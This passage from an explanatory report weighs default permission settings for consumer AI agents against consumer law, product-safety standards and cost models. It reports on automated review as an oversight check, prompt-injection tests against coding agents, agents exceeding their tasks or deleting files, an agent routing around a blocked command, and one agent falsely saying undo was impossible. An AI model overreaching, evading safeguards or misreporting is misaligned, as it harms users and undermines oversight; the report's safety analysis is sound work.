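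A clear warning would greatly strengthen the maker's position, but it might not be enough. Since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, the FTC could argue that a warning doesn't make the harm reasonably avoidable in practice. It could also point to a safer design with few drawbacks, as it did with FrostWire. If the agent moved deleted files to the Trash, she could recover her photos and skilled users would still get nearly all the benefit of full autonomy.

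Under EU law, a practice is unfair only if it is likely to affect a transactional decision, such as whether to buy or keep a product, and clicking a permission button isn't obviously one. Sibony and colleagues note that the proposed regulation would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. If clicking the button were one too, a regulator would ask whether the button was likely to mislead the average consumer, so a misreading common only among novices might not make it unfair. A bright "Allow full access" button beside a faint "Refuse" would be easier to challenge, as would a prompt that kept offering full access after the user had declined it.

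| Test | "Allow full access" alone | With a clear warning beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Least sophisticated consumer (if it applied) | Probably deceptive | Probably acceptable |
| FTC deception | Depends on who the customers are | Probably acceptable |
| FTC unfairness | Arguable, with a stronger case if a safer design would be cheap | Harder to prove, but still possible |
| EU average consumer | Uncertain, and depends partly on the layout | Probably acceptable |
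| EU vulnerable consumer | Relevant only if novices count as vulnerable | The same |
| UK Consumer Duty (if a bank offered the agent) | Probably a breach | Depends on whether customers understand the warning |

These are predictions, since they apply older rules to a new kind of product. The tests differ most in what a warning achieves. A warning would probably satisfy the tests that focus on what people understand from the words, but the unfairness test and the Consumer Duty give regulators more room to consider whether people still come to harm.

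EU consumer law may also not protect the shop owner, because it covers people acting outside their trade and she was tidying up her stock photos. If her neighbour lost family pictures to the same button, he would count as a consumer. The FTC is more flexible and has long treated small businesses as consumers in such cases.

### The case against the lowest standard

A debt collector can meet the lowest standard with little downside, because a clear letter works as well for an expert as for a novice. But if an agent's maker removed "Allow full access" to protect the shop owner, it would also take the option away from an engineer who keeps backups and knows what the button does.

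Truth on the Market's *FTC v Amazon* (2016) objected to the Amazon ruling on similar grounds, arguing that most Amazon customers had never suffered unauthorised charges and never would, yet stricter protections would burden all of them. Amazon had also offered Kindle FreeTime, a tool for controlling children's access to apps and purchases, since 2012. On this view, the company had made a reasonable trade-off between protection and convenience, and parents who wanted more protection could get it. But parents had to know about the risk before they would look for the tool, and the judge found that most customers didn't know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them.

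The cost to the majority can still matter. Suppose an extra confirmation takes each of 1,000 users two minutes a month, and their time is worth $30 an hour. That is 400 hours, or $12,000, a year. If a lost photo collection is worth $1,000, the confirmation has to prevent more than 12 such losses a year to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but the unfairness test involves a similar calculation, because it weighs a practice's benefits against its harm. The least sophisticated consumer test has no such step, because nobody benefits from a misleading letter. A regulator that applied this test to settings without adding one could require a confirmation that cost users more than it saved them.

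A very low standard can also lead companies to treat adults as incapable. The shop owner may decide, after someone explains the risk, that saving an afternoon is worth a small chance of losing last year's stock photos. She knows better than the maker or a regulator how much the time and the photos are worth to her. A rule based on the assumption that she could never understand the choice would deny it to her even after she understood it.

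In *Bringing Down the Average*, Cohen (2020) proposes a compromise for both American and EU consumer law, a "less sophisticated" standard of reasonableness. Under this standard, the shop owner's misunderstanding of "Allow full access" would presumably matter if many other customers of modest skill shared it. The maker still wouldn't have to plan for the least able person imaginable.

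## What do product-safety rules require for untrained users?

Product-safety rules require makers to remove a hazard or guard against it before they rely on a warning. This suits untrained users because most of the protection works even if they don't understand the danger. But few of the rules would protect the shop owner's photos today. Some cover only harm to people, others apply only to certain kinds of AI system, and the EU requirement that software ship with secure defaults doesn't take effect until December 2027.

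### Design, guard, warn

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, ranks protective measures for people who write safety standards. The first choice is a design that removes or reduces the hazard. If that isn't reasonably possible or isn't enough, the maker adds guards and other protective devices. Information for users, such as warnings and instructions, comes last. On a paper shredder, a slot too narrow for a finger is a design measure, a switch that cuts the motor when someone opens the lid is a protective device, and a sticker with a crossed-out hand is a warning.

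The ranking reflects how protections fail. A narrow slot keeps working for as long as the shredder does, but a switch can break or someone can tape it down, and people ignore warning stickers. Under Guide 51, a warning can't replace a design change or guard that the maker should have provided.

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), uses the same order for machines. It doesn't cover property damage, but Guide 51 counts that as harm, so lost photos fit Guide 51 better. Neither document is a law or was written with AI agents in mind.

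A permission prompt is closer to a warning than to a guard. ISO 12100 lists signals and warning devices under information for users. A guard, as the safety-equipment maker IDEC explains, keeps people away from the hazard or stops the machine. A prompt pauses the agent, but whether the photos are safe then depends on the user's answer, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

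The classification is open to dispute. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, puts warning screens in the middle group, alongside physical guards. For an agent, a more useful test is whether a protection still works when the user isn't paying attention. Unlike a prompt, a sandbox passes this test, and so does automated review, although it misses some dangerous actions.

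Guide 51 also gives two reasons not to keep adding prompts. Unnecessary information makes people value the important information less, and a measure against one risk shouldn't create another that is intolerable. The second is roughly what happened with prompt fatigue at Gusto.

### Foreseeable misuse and untrained users

Manufacturers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but should expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. EU machinery law requires them to consider it, according to *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting.

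If an agent's instructions say to use bypass mode only on a computer with nothing valuable on it, someone who uses it on the family laptop is misusing the product. The maker should expect this misuse, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If the instructions contain no such limit, using it there is intended use. The FDA excludes "abnormal use", meaning deliberate recklessness or sabotage that no reasonable design could control. Copying a command from a tutorial to stop the agent's questions is clearly not abnormal use.

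ISO/IEC say makers should predict how children, older people and people with disabilities will behave, and publish separate guides on designing for them. They define a vulnerable consumer as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, a physical or mental condition, or an inability to get safety information. The shop owner fits this definition slightly better than the one in EU consumer law, but not perfectly, because she can open the safety page even though she may not understand what it means for her photos.

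The distinction between home and work protects the shop owner more clearly. An employer can train people, supervise them and make them wear protective equipment, so a risk that is tolerable in a factory may not be in a kitchen. Similarly, a company's administrator can restrict the agent settings its engineers use, but the shop owner has no administrator. Training isn't always enough even at work, since the German operators who disabled machine guards used those machines every day.

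These rules don't require a maker to remove every risk. The goal in Guide 51 is a tolerable risk, which depends partly on cost and on whether the product still does its job. Under the guide, standard-writers should lower the limit when better protection becomes affordable. A short accident record doesn't prove that a product is safe, which matters for consumer agents because they are so new.

### Testing with people who have had no training

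Medical-device makers have the most developed method for finding out what untrained users do. The FDA's recommendations are nonbinding, but the agency expects makers to submit test results when mistakes could cause serious harm. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) describes updated guidance on which applications need these results. A maker that claims its new device involves no critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, should explain why.

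The final test should use the finished product in realistic conditions and cover every critical task. It should include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and the FDA treats professionals and lay people as distinct groups. If most buyers will receive no training, the participants shouldn't get any. They can consult the instructions, but nobody should tell them to. The maker's employees normally can't take part. Participants shouldn't think aloud as they work, because real users don't.

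Fifteen people are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If a share *p* of a group would make a mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>.

| Share of the group who would make the mistake | Chance of seeing it among 15 people |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

This also shows why the groups need to be separate. Suppose a fifth of novices would make a mistake that no programmer would. A test with 12 programmers and three novices would have a 49% chance of revealing it, compared with 96% for a test with 15 novices.

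The FDA defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that the maker didn't expect and that leads to a result the user didn't expect. The result must also have been harmful or potentially harmful, and a device failure can't have been its only cause. The definition applies whether or not the user was careless. If the shop owner approves a command because she thinks it will remove duplicates, and it removes the originals, she has made a use error and the maker should look for a cause in the design.

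An agent maker could adapt the test by giving 15 office workers and 15 programmers laptops filled with realistic files. The agent would propose one harmful deletion, and the maker would record who approved it, who noticed and who could restore the files. Professional testers like Anthropic's wouldn't count as lay users. If the office workers failed, the maker couldn't just promise a clearer prompt or a tutorial. The FDA accepts new instructions or extra training as a remedy only with evidence that they reduce the risk enough.

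### Which rules apply to agents?

| Rule | Which agents it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Those that could endanger consumers' health or safety, if stand-alone software counts as a product | December 13, 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial software that users install, plus the maker's cloud services it depends on | December 11, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | High-risk systems only | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
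| UK ban on universal default passwords | Those built into connected consumer devices | April 29, 2024 |
| US "secure by default" guidance | Any, but voluntarily | 2023 |

**The EU's General Product Safety Regulation** requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use. It covers products that consumers are likely to use even if the maker intended them for professionals, so calling an agent a developer tool would be a weak defense. Makers must consider vulnerable consumers and, where relevant, a product's ability to learn and change. The regulation protects people's health and safety, so it would be relevant if an agent turned off the heating in an elderly person's home, but probably not if it deleted photos. It is unclear whether software sold on its own is a product under the regulation.

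The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has the most direct rule on defaults. It requires makers to ship products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users return them to their original state. The only exception is for a tailor-made product whose maker and business customer agree otherwise. Automatic security updates, where applicable, must also be on by default, with an easy way to turn them off.

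Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance published in July, says the act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that runs remotely. A maker's cloud service is covered if an installed product needs it to perform one of its functions. A desktop agent such as Cowork would be covered, probably along with the servers that run its model. An agent that people reach only through a website would mostly fall outside the act, although it could expose the shop owner's email to the same risks.

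The main duties generally don't apply to free open-source software if nobody makes money from it. A company or foundation that supports such software may have lighter duties. This could leave a gap in coverage for agents like OpenClaw, which novices can install with a single command.

The act doesn't define a secure default for an agent. A default setting that lets anyone trick the shop owner's agent into running commands by sending her an email would be hard to call secure. It is less clear whether the duty covers an agent that deletes files by mistake, with no attacker involved. The act also requires makers to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised. The shop owner could argue that she never authorised the deletion, and the maker could answer that she did when she gave the agent access to the folder. Resetting the agent to its original state would restore its settings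 but wouldn't recover her photos.

Most of these duties begin on December 11, 2027, though makers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited weaknesses since September 11, 2026. Products on the market by December 2027 need to meet the full requirements only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards.

The AI Act comes closest to the engineers' order. Under Article 9(5), providers of high-risk AI systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, and then supply information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer, the Act's term for anyone who uses the system professionally. The shop owner tidying up stock photos would qualify as a deployer, but her neighbour with his family pictures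 would not. EU consumer law covers the neighbour but not the shop owner.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. A stream of prompts that people approve out of habit would meet that requirement poorly. But another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, so the act's oversight rules are meant more for trained workers than for novices at home.

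High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some used in regulated products such as medical devices, but not an agent for tidying desktops. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, also clarifies that software intended only for convenience, automation or assistance to users doesn't perform a safety function. The amendments postponed Articles 9 and 14 to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The same law requires companies to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but not among their customers.

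Since December 2, 2026, one of the amendments to the act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. When judging those safeguards, the provider must consider how people might get around them. No equivalent rule covers a user who switches off an agent's checks, but the amendment shows that lawmakers are willing to hold AI companies responsible for foreseeable misuse.

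The United Kingdom bans makers of connected consumer devices from giving every unit the same default password. Each device must have its own password or let the owner set one. This design requirement protects buyers from shared passwords even if they have never heard of the problem. The ban doesn't cover ordinary laptops or agents downloaded onto them, but it could cover a smart speaker with an agent built in.

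In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published "secure by default" guidance, which calls for software makers to ship products that are secure without extra work or payment from customers. Many makers publish a "hardening guide", a list of settings that customers should tighten. The guidance recommends a "loosening guide" instead, which explains the risks of relaxing each setting, so that only customers who want less protection need to read it. This approach would suit AI agents well, but the guidance is voluntary.

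### The only copy of the photos

Under Guide 51, a product's maker first identifies the likely users and what they will do, then identifies each hazard, estimates the risk and reduces it until it is tolerable. For a desktop agent, the likely users include people who have no backup and can't read commands. The intended use is sorting files, often with nobody watching. The maker should also expect some users to give the agent access to more folders than it needs, or to turn on full autonomy to stop its questions.

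The hazard here is that the agent permanently deletes the only copy of the shop owner's product photos. Nobody knows how often this would happen. The probability of use errors is also very hard to determine, so the FDA puts more weight on how bad the harm would be. The shop owner's loss would be serious and permanent.

| Level | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The agent can move and rename files but not delete them. Anything it discards stays in a recovery folder for 30 days. | She may not notice a missing photo in time. |
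| Design | The product copies the folder before the agent starts. | The laptop may not have enough space, and a disk failure would destroy both copies. |
| Guard | A sandbox keeps the agent out of other folders and away from the copy. | The agent can still damage the photos it is sorting. |
| Guard | Automated review blocks commands that delete or overwrite files. | The reviewer will miss some. |
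| Information | A prompt explains that the agent wants to delete 212 photos and that no other copy exists. | She may approve it without reading. |

The design measures change the outcome most. With a second copy, the shop owner loses a few minutes to a mistaken deletion instead of a year of pictures, even if she didn't spot the bad command and the maker didn't predict it. The recovery folder works only if the agent can't run arbitrary commands, because those can delete files without using it, as happened to Nick Davidov's family photos. An agent for sorting files needs only a few simple operations, but a programming agent usually needs to run arbitrary commands.

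The guards matter when the design measures fail, for example because the laptop has no room for a copy. The prompt has the smallest role and would be most useful if it appeared only when the agent was about to do something irreversible.

ISO and IEC advise standard-writers to set measurable requirements, such as a vehicle's stopping distance at a given speed. A comparable requirement for this agent might be that an untrained user can, without help, take no more than five minutes to restore everything the agent discarded in the past 30 days. A maker could test this with 15 shop owners.

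### Where the comparison with physical products weakens

A shredder has one job, so its maker can list the ways it might hurt someone. Users can give an agent almost any task, so its maker can't test every critical one. The maker can still list the actions that can do damage, such as deleting files, sending messages, spending money and revealing private information, and add protections to each one whatever the task. Harm from a combination of harmless-looking steps is harder to cover, as with the invoice file for the auditor.

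Laws that depend on a product's intended purpose are also hard to apply to open-ended use. If the shop owner asks her desktop agent to rank applicants for a sales job, that use is high-risk under the AI Act. If the maker never intended it, the act can treat her as the provider, with duties designed for a company that builds such systems.

Agents also change after people buy them. A new model can alter how an agent behaves overnight, and a company can replace the default itself, as Anthropic did in August. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an update legally creates a new product if it changes the product's purpose, greatly changes its security risks or affects whether it meets the requirements. According to Orrick, the maker doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the change didn't affect. It is hard to know which behaviour a new model leaves unaffected, so this rule suits a machine with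 a new motor better than an agent. Updates also let a maker send every user a safer default within hours, whereas a shredder with a faulty switch needs a recall.

An agent can find a way around a safeguard, which a shredder's blades cannot do. If a maker blocks one deletion command, the agent may use another with the same effect to finish its task, so a list of forbidden commands protects less than it appears to. A separate copy of the photos that the agent has no permission to change protects them whichever command it uses.

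## Which default protects novices without driving skilled users away?

On current evidence, the best general default is automated review inside a sandbox, with permission prompts only for the few irreversible actions. It protects novices much better than a stream of prompts, and it interrupts experts so rarely that most have little reason to switch it off. Undo, spending caps and delays can limit the damage when the reviewing model makes a mistake.

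### Helping people who err without burdening the rest

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a principle for such choices called asymmetric paternalism, which favours rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to others. A rule passes if its benefit to each person who errs, multiplied by the share of people who err, exceeds the total of the harm to each person who doesn't err, multiplied by their share, the cost of running the rule, and any profits that firms lose.

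Sending an agent's deletions to the Trash is a good default by this test, because the only drawback for an engineer is that it uses some disk space. Banning every command that can delete a file would be a poor one, because it would stop her agent from doing ordinary programming work.

Defaults are usually only a small inconvenience to experts, who can change them. But a maker still has to decide whether to set a default or make each user choose. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied this question for retirement saving in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*. When one company required new employees to state a choice, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up themselves. In their model, requiring a choice works best when people want very different things and tend to put off decisions, while a default works better when people know too little to choose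 well.

Agent users' needs differ widely, which favours asking them to choose, but a novice picking a permission mode on the first day would be guessing. The agent's maker can instead set the mode and ask the novice about things she does know, such as which folder needs tidying and whether it holds the only copy of any file.

### The skilled user's case

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to upgrade an old program overnight. The agent works in a container, an isolated and disposable environment that holds a copy of the code and no passwords. If the agent deletes everything, she can start a new container. A permission prompt at 1 a.m. protects nothing she cares about and stops the job until she wakes up. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes much the same problem with the prompts that were then the product's default, which kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

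Full access may be the right setting for this engineer. OpenAI recommends it when Codex is in a container where Codex's own sandbox can't run, because the container then provides the isolation.

Automated review can also get in a skilled user's way. Claude Code's reviewer at first treats only her current project as trusted, so it may classify her company's own storage as an outside destination until she adds it to the settings. If the agent is running with no way to ask her questions, Claude Code ends the job after repeated blocks, and she could lose a night's work. Someone who actually checks every command may be less safe with the reviewer, and Anthropic accepts that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for them.

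Other users want fewer prompts but not bypass mode. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user who tracks software tasks in the note-taking service Notion complains about having to confirm every small update. The user proposes standing permission for chosen pages, or for the next 30 minutes, with confirmation only for destructive actions. If a maker offers only "always ask" and "never ask", a user like this may get much less protection than they wanted.

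Experts can also get around a default that annoys them by turning on bypass mode, writing a script that approves every request, or switching to a rival product. The default then no longer protects them, and they may lose checks they would have accepted.

But the engineer may overestimate how well she has isolated the agent or how carefully she reads. OpenAI doesn't leave this decision to its own engineers. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes company settings that confine the agent to a sandbox and rule out full access, and staff cannot override them. Common harmless commands still run without a prompt, and automated review handles many requests to go outside the sandbox. These engineers know Codex as well as anyone, and the company evidently thinks they can work quickly without bypass mode.

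### A worked example

Suppose one session in 100 contains a dangerous action, which would cost a novice $2,000 but an expert $500, because the expert can repair more of the damage. Permission prompts take up $1 worth of the user's attention per session, and automated review adds a delay worth $0.10. These figures are invented, but the catch rates of 14% and 89% come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

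The average loss per session is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *a*, where *p* is the chance of a dangerous action, *d* is the share of dangerous actions that the check catches, *L* is the loss from one it misses, and *a* is the loss from the check itself.

| Setting | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | (1% × 86% × $2,000) + $1 = $18.20 | (1% × 86% × $500) + $1 = $5.30 |
| Automated review | (1% × 11% × $2,000) + $0.10 = $2.30 | (1% × 11% × $500) + $0.10 = $0.65 |
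| Bypass mode | 1% × $2,000 = $20.00 | 1% × $500 = $5.00 |

Compared with bypass mode, prompts leave the novice only $1.80 a session better off and the expert $0.30 worse off, so the expert has good reason to turn them off. Automated review leaves the expert $4.35 a session better off than bypass mode, so the maker doesn't have to force her to keep it.

Under Camerer and colleagues' test, moving everyone from bypass mode to prompts is worthwhile only if more than one in seven users is a novice, even if the change costs the maker nothing. Moving everyone to automated review is worthwhile whatever the share of novices, because both novices and skilled users gain.

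A novice would have to catch 93.5% of dangerous actions for prompts to match automated review. For the expert, prompts would be worse than review even if she caught every dangerous action, because the $1 she spends on prompts is more than the whole cost of review. If the novice's catch rate fell to 5%, as the testers' did after 50 prompts, the prompts would save her exactly what they cost. Using both checks on every action would raise the novice's cost from $2.30 to about $3.20, because the testers caught so little of what the automated reviewer missed.

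A novice can also reject prompts because she underestimates the danger. If she thinks only one session in 300 contains a dangerous action, she will expect prompts to save her $0.93 for every $1 worth of attention they take, so bypass mode will seem better to her.

### Changing the assumptions

Automated review still has the lowest cost per session under most plausible changes to these numbers. Each cell below lists that cost for prompts, automated review and bypass mode, in that order.

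| Change to the example | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18.20 / $2.30 / $20.00 | $5.30 / $0.65 / $5.00 |
| Users catch 60% at the prompt | $9.00 / $2.30 / $20.00 | $3.00 / $0.65 / $5.00 |
| The reviewer catches only 50% | $18.20 / $10.10 / $20.00 | $5.30 / $2.60 / $5.00 |
| Wrongly blocked work costs $1 a session | $18.20 / $3.30 / $20.00 | $5.30 / $1.65 / $5.00 |
| One session in 1,000 is dangerous | $2.72 / $0.32 / $2.00 | $1.43 / $0.16 / $0.50 |
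| The expert works in a container, with $5 at stake | – | $1.04 / $0.11 / $0.05 |

The engineer with the container is the exception, because bypass mode is cheapest for her. The difference is only about five cents a session, so starting her on automated review costs her little as long as she can change the setting.

The reviewer may catch less for novices than it did in Anthropic's experiment, because it relies on the user's words to determine what she has allowed, and novices may give vaguer instructions. But prompts would be the better choice for novices only if the reviewer's catch rate fell below 9.5%.

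Wrongly blocked work matters more to experts, who give agents longer and more unusual tasks. When Anthropic ran its reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, five sessions of 50 actions each would average one wrong block in total. The agent usually finds another way to do the job after a block. In the example, the expert would do better in bypass mode only if each wrong block cost her more than $21.75. A block that stops an overnight job at 1 a.m. could easily cost that much, but one that leads to a retry of a few seconds would not.

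A novice may also want a stricter reviewer than an expert does. Anthropic's system applies a fast filter, then a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check greatly reduced wrongful blocks but raised the share of missed overreach to 17%.

If a session has 50 actions and each wrong block costs $0.50, the filter alone would cost the novice about $3.45 a session in losses and wrong blocks, and the full system about $3.50. The expert's cost would be about $2.46 with the filter alone and $0.95 with the full system. The expert clearly benefits from the slower check, while the novice comes out about even and would prefer the strict filter if she had more than $2,000 to lose. The test contained only 52 cases of overreach, so the exact figures shouldn't be relied on.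 They do suggest that a maker could let users choose between "strict" and "standard" review, which would be safer than letting them choose between review and none.

Each check is less useful when the model misbehaves less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. In another OpenAI test, where models operated a computer, automated review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra, according to a developer guide from Tenten. Neither test shows how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

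If dangerous actions were ten times rarer than in the original example, prompts would cost even the novice more than bypass mode would. Automated review would still be worth ten cents to her as long as at least about one session in 18,000 was dangerous and the review still caught 89% of dangerous actions. If it caught only a quarter of them, at least one session in 5,000 would have to be dangerous.

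### Anthropic's change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who hadn't set a default moved to it automatically and received a notice. Those who had chosen another mode kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Large organisations and developers who used Claude through its programming interface still had to opt in at first. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing the reviewer uses, which removed one reason to turn it off. On October 22 it announced that the following week automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

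Anthropic's supporting data come entirely from Claude Code. When Anthropic extended the default to its other apps, it assumed that a check tested mainly on programming would also work for office tasks and for people like the shop owner. This is plausible, since deleting a folder is much the same action in any of these apps. But an office worker may have no version control, and the reviewer may not know which of her files are irreplaceable.

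Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 included only accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10. A 0 meant a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

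Serious, unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with automated review. These figures count harm that scored at least 7 for severity, but the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages would be misleading if the safety systems flagged one kind of session more often than the other. Suppose they flagged 100 of every 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of every 100,000 with automated review. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 7.2 of every 100,000 with automated review, so automated review would look slightly worse. Anthropic did not report how often its systems flagged each kind, so this comparison is weaker evidence than its experiment, in which people and the automated reviewer judged the same commands.

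The comparison is even less conclusive for novices because Anthropic did not report results by skill. Automated review was also optional in May and June, so the people who used it may have been more careful or better informed than those who now get it by default. The severity scale also suits companies better than households. Losing 15 years of family photos might score well below 7, although the family would consider it a disaster.

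Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer can follow this advice because she knows which database her customers are using. A novice may not recognise a high-stakes change, so the product needs to identify it for her, for example by always stopping before a permanent deletion.

A maker can improve automated review for all users at once with a software update, but it can't improve their attention at the fiftieth prompt that way. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with simulated attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

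### Codex, Dots, Muse and OpenClaw

Other agents start with different combinations of checks.

| Agent | Where it works | What it can do without asking | Main checks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's computer | In a sandbox | Read and edit files and run commands in its working folder | Asks the user before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Dots | On its own cloud computer, with access to connected accounts | Read connected apps and look for ways to help | A separate check before it acts, and user approval for each purchase |
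| Muse | On its own virtual machine, with access to connected accounts | "Low-risk" tasks | Sentinel allows or blocks each action, or asks the user |
| OpenClaw | Wherever its owner installs it | Depends on how its owner sets it up | The owner has to decide on the limits |

In May 2026 Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how users can send most of them to a reviewing model instead. That model reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it doesn't check actions the sandbox already allows, such as overwriting a photo in the working folder.

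Programmers can also usually restore earlier versions of their files, because Codex cannot by default change a project's Git history, even in a folder it can edit. The shop owner's desktop has no such history, so the same default gives less protection to the shop owner, who needs it more.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Codex also lets users approve one retry instead of switching the reviewer off. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still block the action. This lets an engineer correct a single mistake and keep the check on for the rest of the night.

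When nobody has given them a task, OpenAI's Dots start cautiously, using read-only tools to look through connected apps (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Users can choose what the agent does on its own and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

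OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules, which users set themselves, and a separate check before a dot acts. For novices, the check matters more than Custom Rules, since the participants who wrote their own rules in Yan's experiment blocked the least overreach. Overreach may be common on long jobs. Techkoll's *Dots har kommit till Sverige* (2026), an AI-written article from a Swedish technology site, reports that OpenAI flagged 19.7% of its own test runs because a dot went beyond its task when given many tasks in a row. The share is probably lower in everyday use because the test was demanding.

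Muse shows the user only some decisions. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse asks the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase. This suits novices as long as Sentinel classifies actions well, because a prompt about an email is easier to judge than one about a command. Gear Live (2026) adds that Muse keeps a record of its actions, which could help a user work out what went wrong.

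OpenClaw leaves much more to its owner. A security guide from Clawdbot (2025), the open-source agent's name at the time, warns that the agent can run any command and that no setup is perfectly secure. The guide tells owners to decide who can message the agent, where it can act and what it can access. An engineer will recognise these as the right questions, but a novice who copied a one-line install command may never see them.

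The same kind of check can also protect one agent more than another. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could redirect coding agents. With automated review, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models, while about 0.09% of attempts succeeded in bypass mode. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 5.83% with automated review and 19.03% with full access. Going without automated review therefore increased the risk from these attacks much more for Codex users. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

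Makers can also limit how much protection one click removes. OpenAI says ChatGPT's usual account-wide menu has no "Allow all actions" option, though users may be able to choose it for a single app. Someone tired of prompts about a task list could then turn them off for that app and keep them for email. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* describes an assistant whose "YOLO" mode approves everything except explicitly dangerous operations. This gives an expert nearly all the speed of bypass mode while keeping some protection for a novice who copies the setting from a tutorial.

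Many people seem to want an agent that does most of the work but leaves the final decision to them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine everyday tasks from a set of 45. In written answers, participants often favoured letting AI do much of a task while a person stayed involved or kept final authority. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health care. A default that drafts an email and stops before sending it would fit these preferences, but participants were judging imagined tasks and might feel differently after having to approve many emails.

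### Protections that need no judgement

A sandbox works however little the user understands, but someone has to maintain it. Each new ability may need its own configuration, and tasks that need the internet or the rest of the computer are harder to do inside it. Dots and Muse avoid much of this because they run on separate computers, where a mistaken command can't reach the files on the user's laptop. They can still do damage through the accounts the user connects. An agent with permission to change a mailbox can delete email, so the safer default is to let it only read messages, with more access granted for a particular task.

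Backups and undo reduce the loss after a mistake. In the worked example, if undo recovered 90% of the novice's losses, even bypass mode would cost her only $2 a session, slightly less than automated review without undo. Undo can't recover everything, though. If half of her expected loss came from payments and messages that couldn't be undone, bypass mode with undo would cost her $11 a session. Adding automated review would reduce that to $1.31.

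Undo helps only if people know it is available, and Jason Lemkin's agent wrongly told him it wasn't. According to a lecture at UT Austin, the agent's account was the only record of what it had done in an accident of this kind. The product should therefore keep a separate list of changes, with an "Undo" button that works even if the agent says recovery is impossible.

A spending cap limits the loss even if the user approves everything. Makers currently rely more on having users approve each purchase. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dots users review the items and total, then approve with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the real card number. The scan confirms who approved the purchase, but users can approve without reading the total. OpenAI expects people to eventually delegate purchases entirely and set limits by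 amount, category or period. The company takes no cut of purchases for now, so it doesn't yet have a bank's motive to encourage careless spending.

Muse pays with a one-time virtual card, according to ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. This protects the real card details but doesn't cap total spending, because an agent could make many purchases with a new card each time. A $30 limit per purchase doesn't cap the total either, since ten purchases of $25 come to $250.

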